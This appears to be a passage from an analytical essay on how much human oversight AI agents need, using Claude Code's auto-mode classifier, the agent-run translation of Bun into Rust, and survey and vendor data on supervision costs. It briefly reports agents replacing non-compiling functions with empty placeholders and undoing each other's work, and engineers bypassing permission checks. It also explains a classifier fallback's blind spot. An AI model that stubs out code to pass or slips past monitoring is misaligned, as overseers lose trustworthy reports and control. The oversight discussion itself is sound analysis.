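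Claude Code already switches back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This puts a person back in control when something unusual is happening, but a harmful action that the classifier allowed would not trigger the switch.

### The Bun port and tests that replace approval

In May 2026, agents translated Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer watching. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had caused it to crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude do the translation. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

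Up to 64 agents worked at a time. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

Nobody could have approved this work line by line. The final change added just over a million lines, which would take one person about 3,400 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests, which contained more than a million checks. Willison points out that the tests were so useful because they were written in a third language, TypeScript, and could check both the old version and the new one.

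The agents still needed direction. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. When agents began undoing each other's work, he banned the commands responsible. When they substituted empty placeholders for functions that did not compile, he changed the instructions for the whole process, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging the result, he confirmed that the tests were running. He replaced thousands of small approvals with a fixed procedure, a check of the plan and a decision at the end.

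Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, the original code updated a list inside a safety check. Rust leaves out that type of check in the version it builds for users, so the update was missing there, although the developers' version worked. Willison found signs that his copy of Claude Code was running on the new version of Bun, which supports Sumner's claim that it was already in use.

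A business decision is suitable for this approach if a test can judge the result before it takes effect, at low cost and without relying on the agent's own account:

| Task | Test before it takes effect | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Move customer records to a new database | Compare every record and total with the old database | Errors that were already in the old records |
| Calculate payroll with a new system | Run both systems for a month and compare the payments | Situations that did not arise that month |
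| Match payments to invoices | Check that amounts agree and that no invoice appears twice | A false invoice with consistent figures |
| Approve a loan | Check the income and debt figures | Whether the applicant will repay |
| Dismiss an employee | Check dates and records | Whether dismissal is fair |

In the first three tasks, the correct result already exists or has to match something the agent doesn't control. The last two involve a prediction or a judgement, so tests can cover only part of the decision. Sumner could also correct the 19 faults after they appeared, whereas the lender may not recover a loan even if it corrects its software.

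### The case against excess supervision

Critics argue that a company can supervise an agent so closely that it gains nothing from using one. Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes for a loan file and an agent needs two. With a 20-minute review at the end, the lender saves 38 minutes. If an underwriter instead spent five minutes approving each of the 12 model steps, the file would take 62 minutes, which is longer than without the agent.

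MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* draws on a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, based on a survey of more than 2,000 people. The report warns that too much supervision can cancel the benefits of autonomy, while too little exposes a company to risk. It recommends adjusting oversight to the context and the agent's performance. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) similarly argues that once coding agents work for hours or several run at the same time, the person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck.

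Excess supervision can also make a system less safe. Anthropic reports that constant approval prompts at Gusto, a software company, were pushing engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. In Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the comparison does not prove that manual approval caused the difference.

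Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. These customers may have been more active to begin with, and more changes do not necessarily mean more useful software.

The advisory firm Forrester is more cautious about software that manages sales. It argues that "autonomy should be earned, not assumed", because a wrongly classified customer can distort forecasts and decisions throughout a company. It also concedes that AI with too little autonomy brings only small improvements. Forrester offers no measured results to support this opinion, but it recommends approval thresholds and clear escalation paths, which are compatible with much of what the critics want.

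The critics' evidence is strongest against asking people to approve every small action, and most of it comes from coding. Even Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the $15,000 loan, one $12 review before the payout would save up to $210 on average if the underwriter caught 70% of errors, and about $41 if the underwriter did no better than Anthropic's testers.
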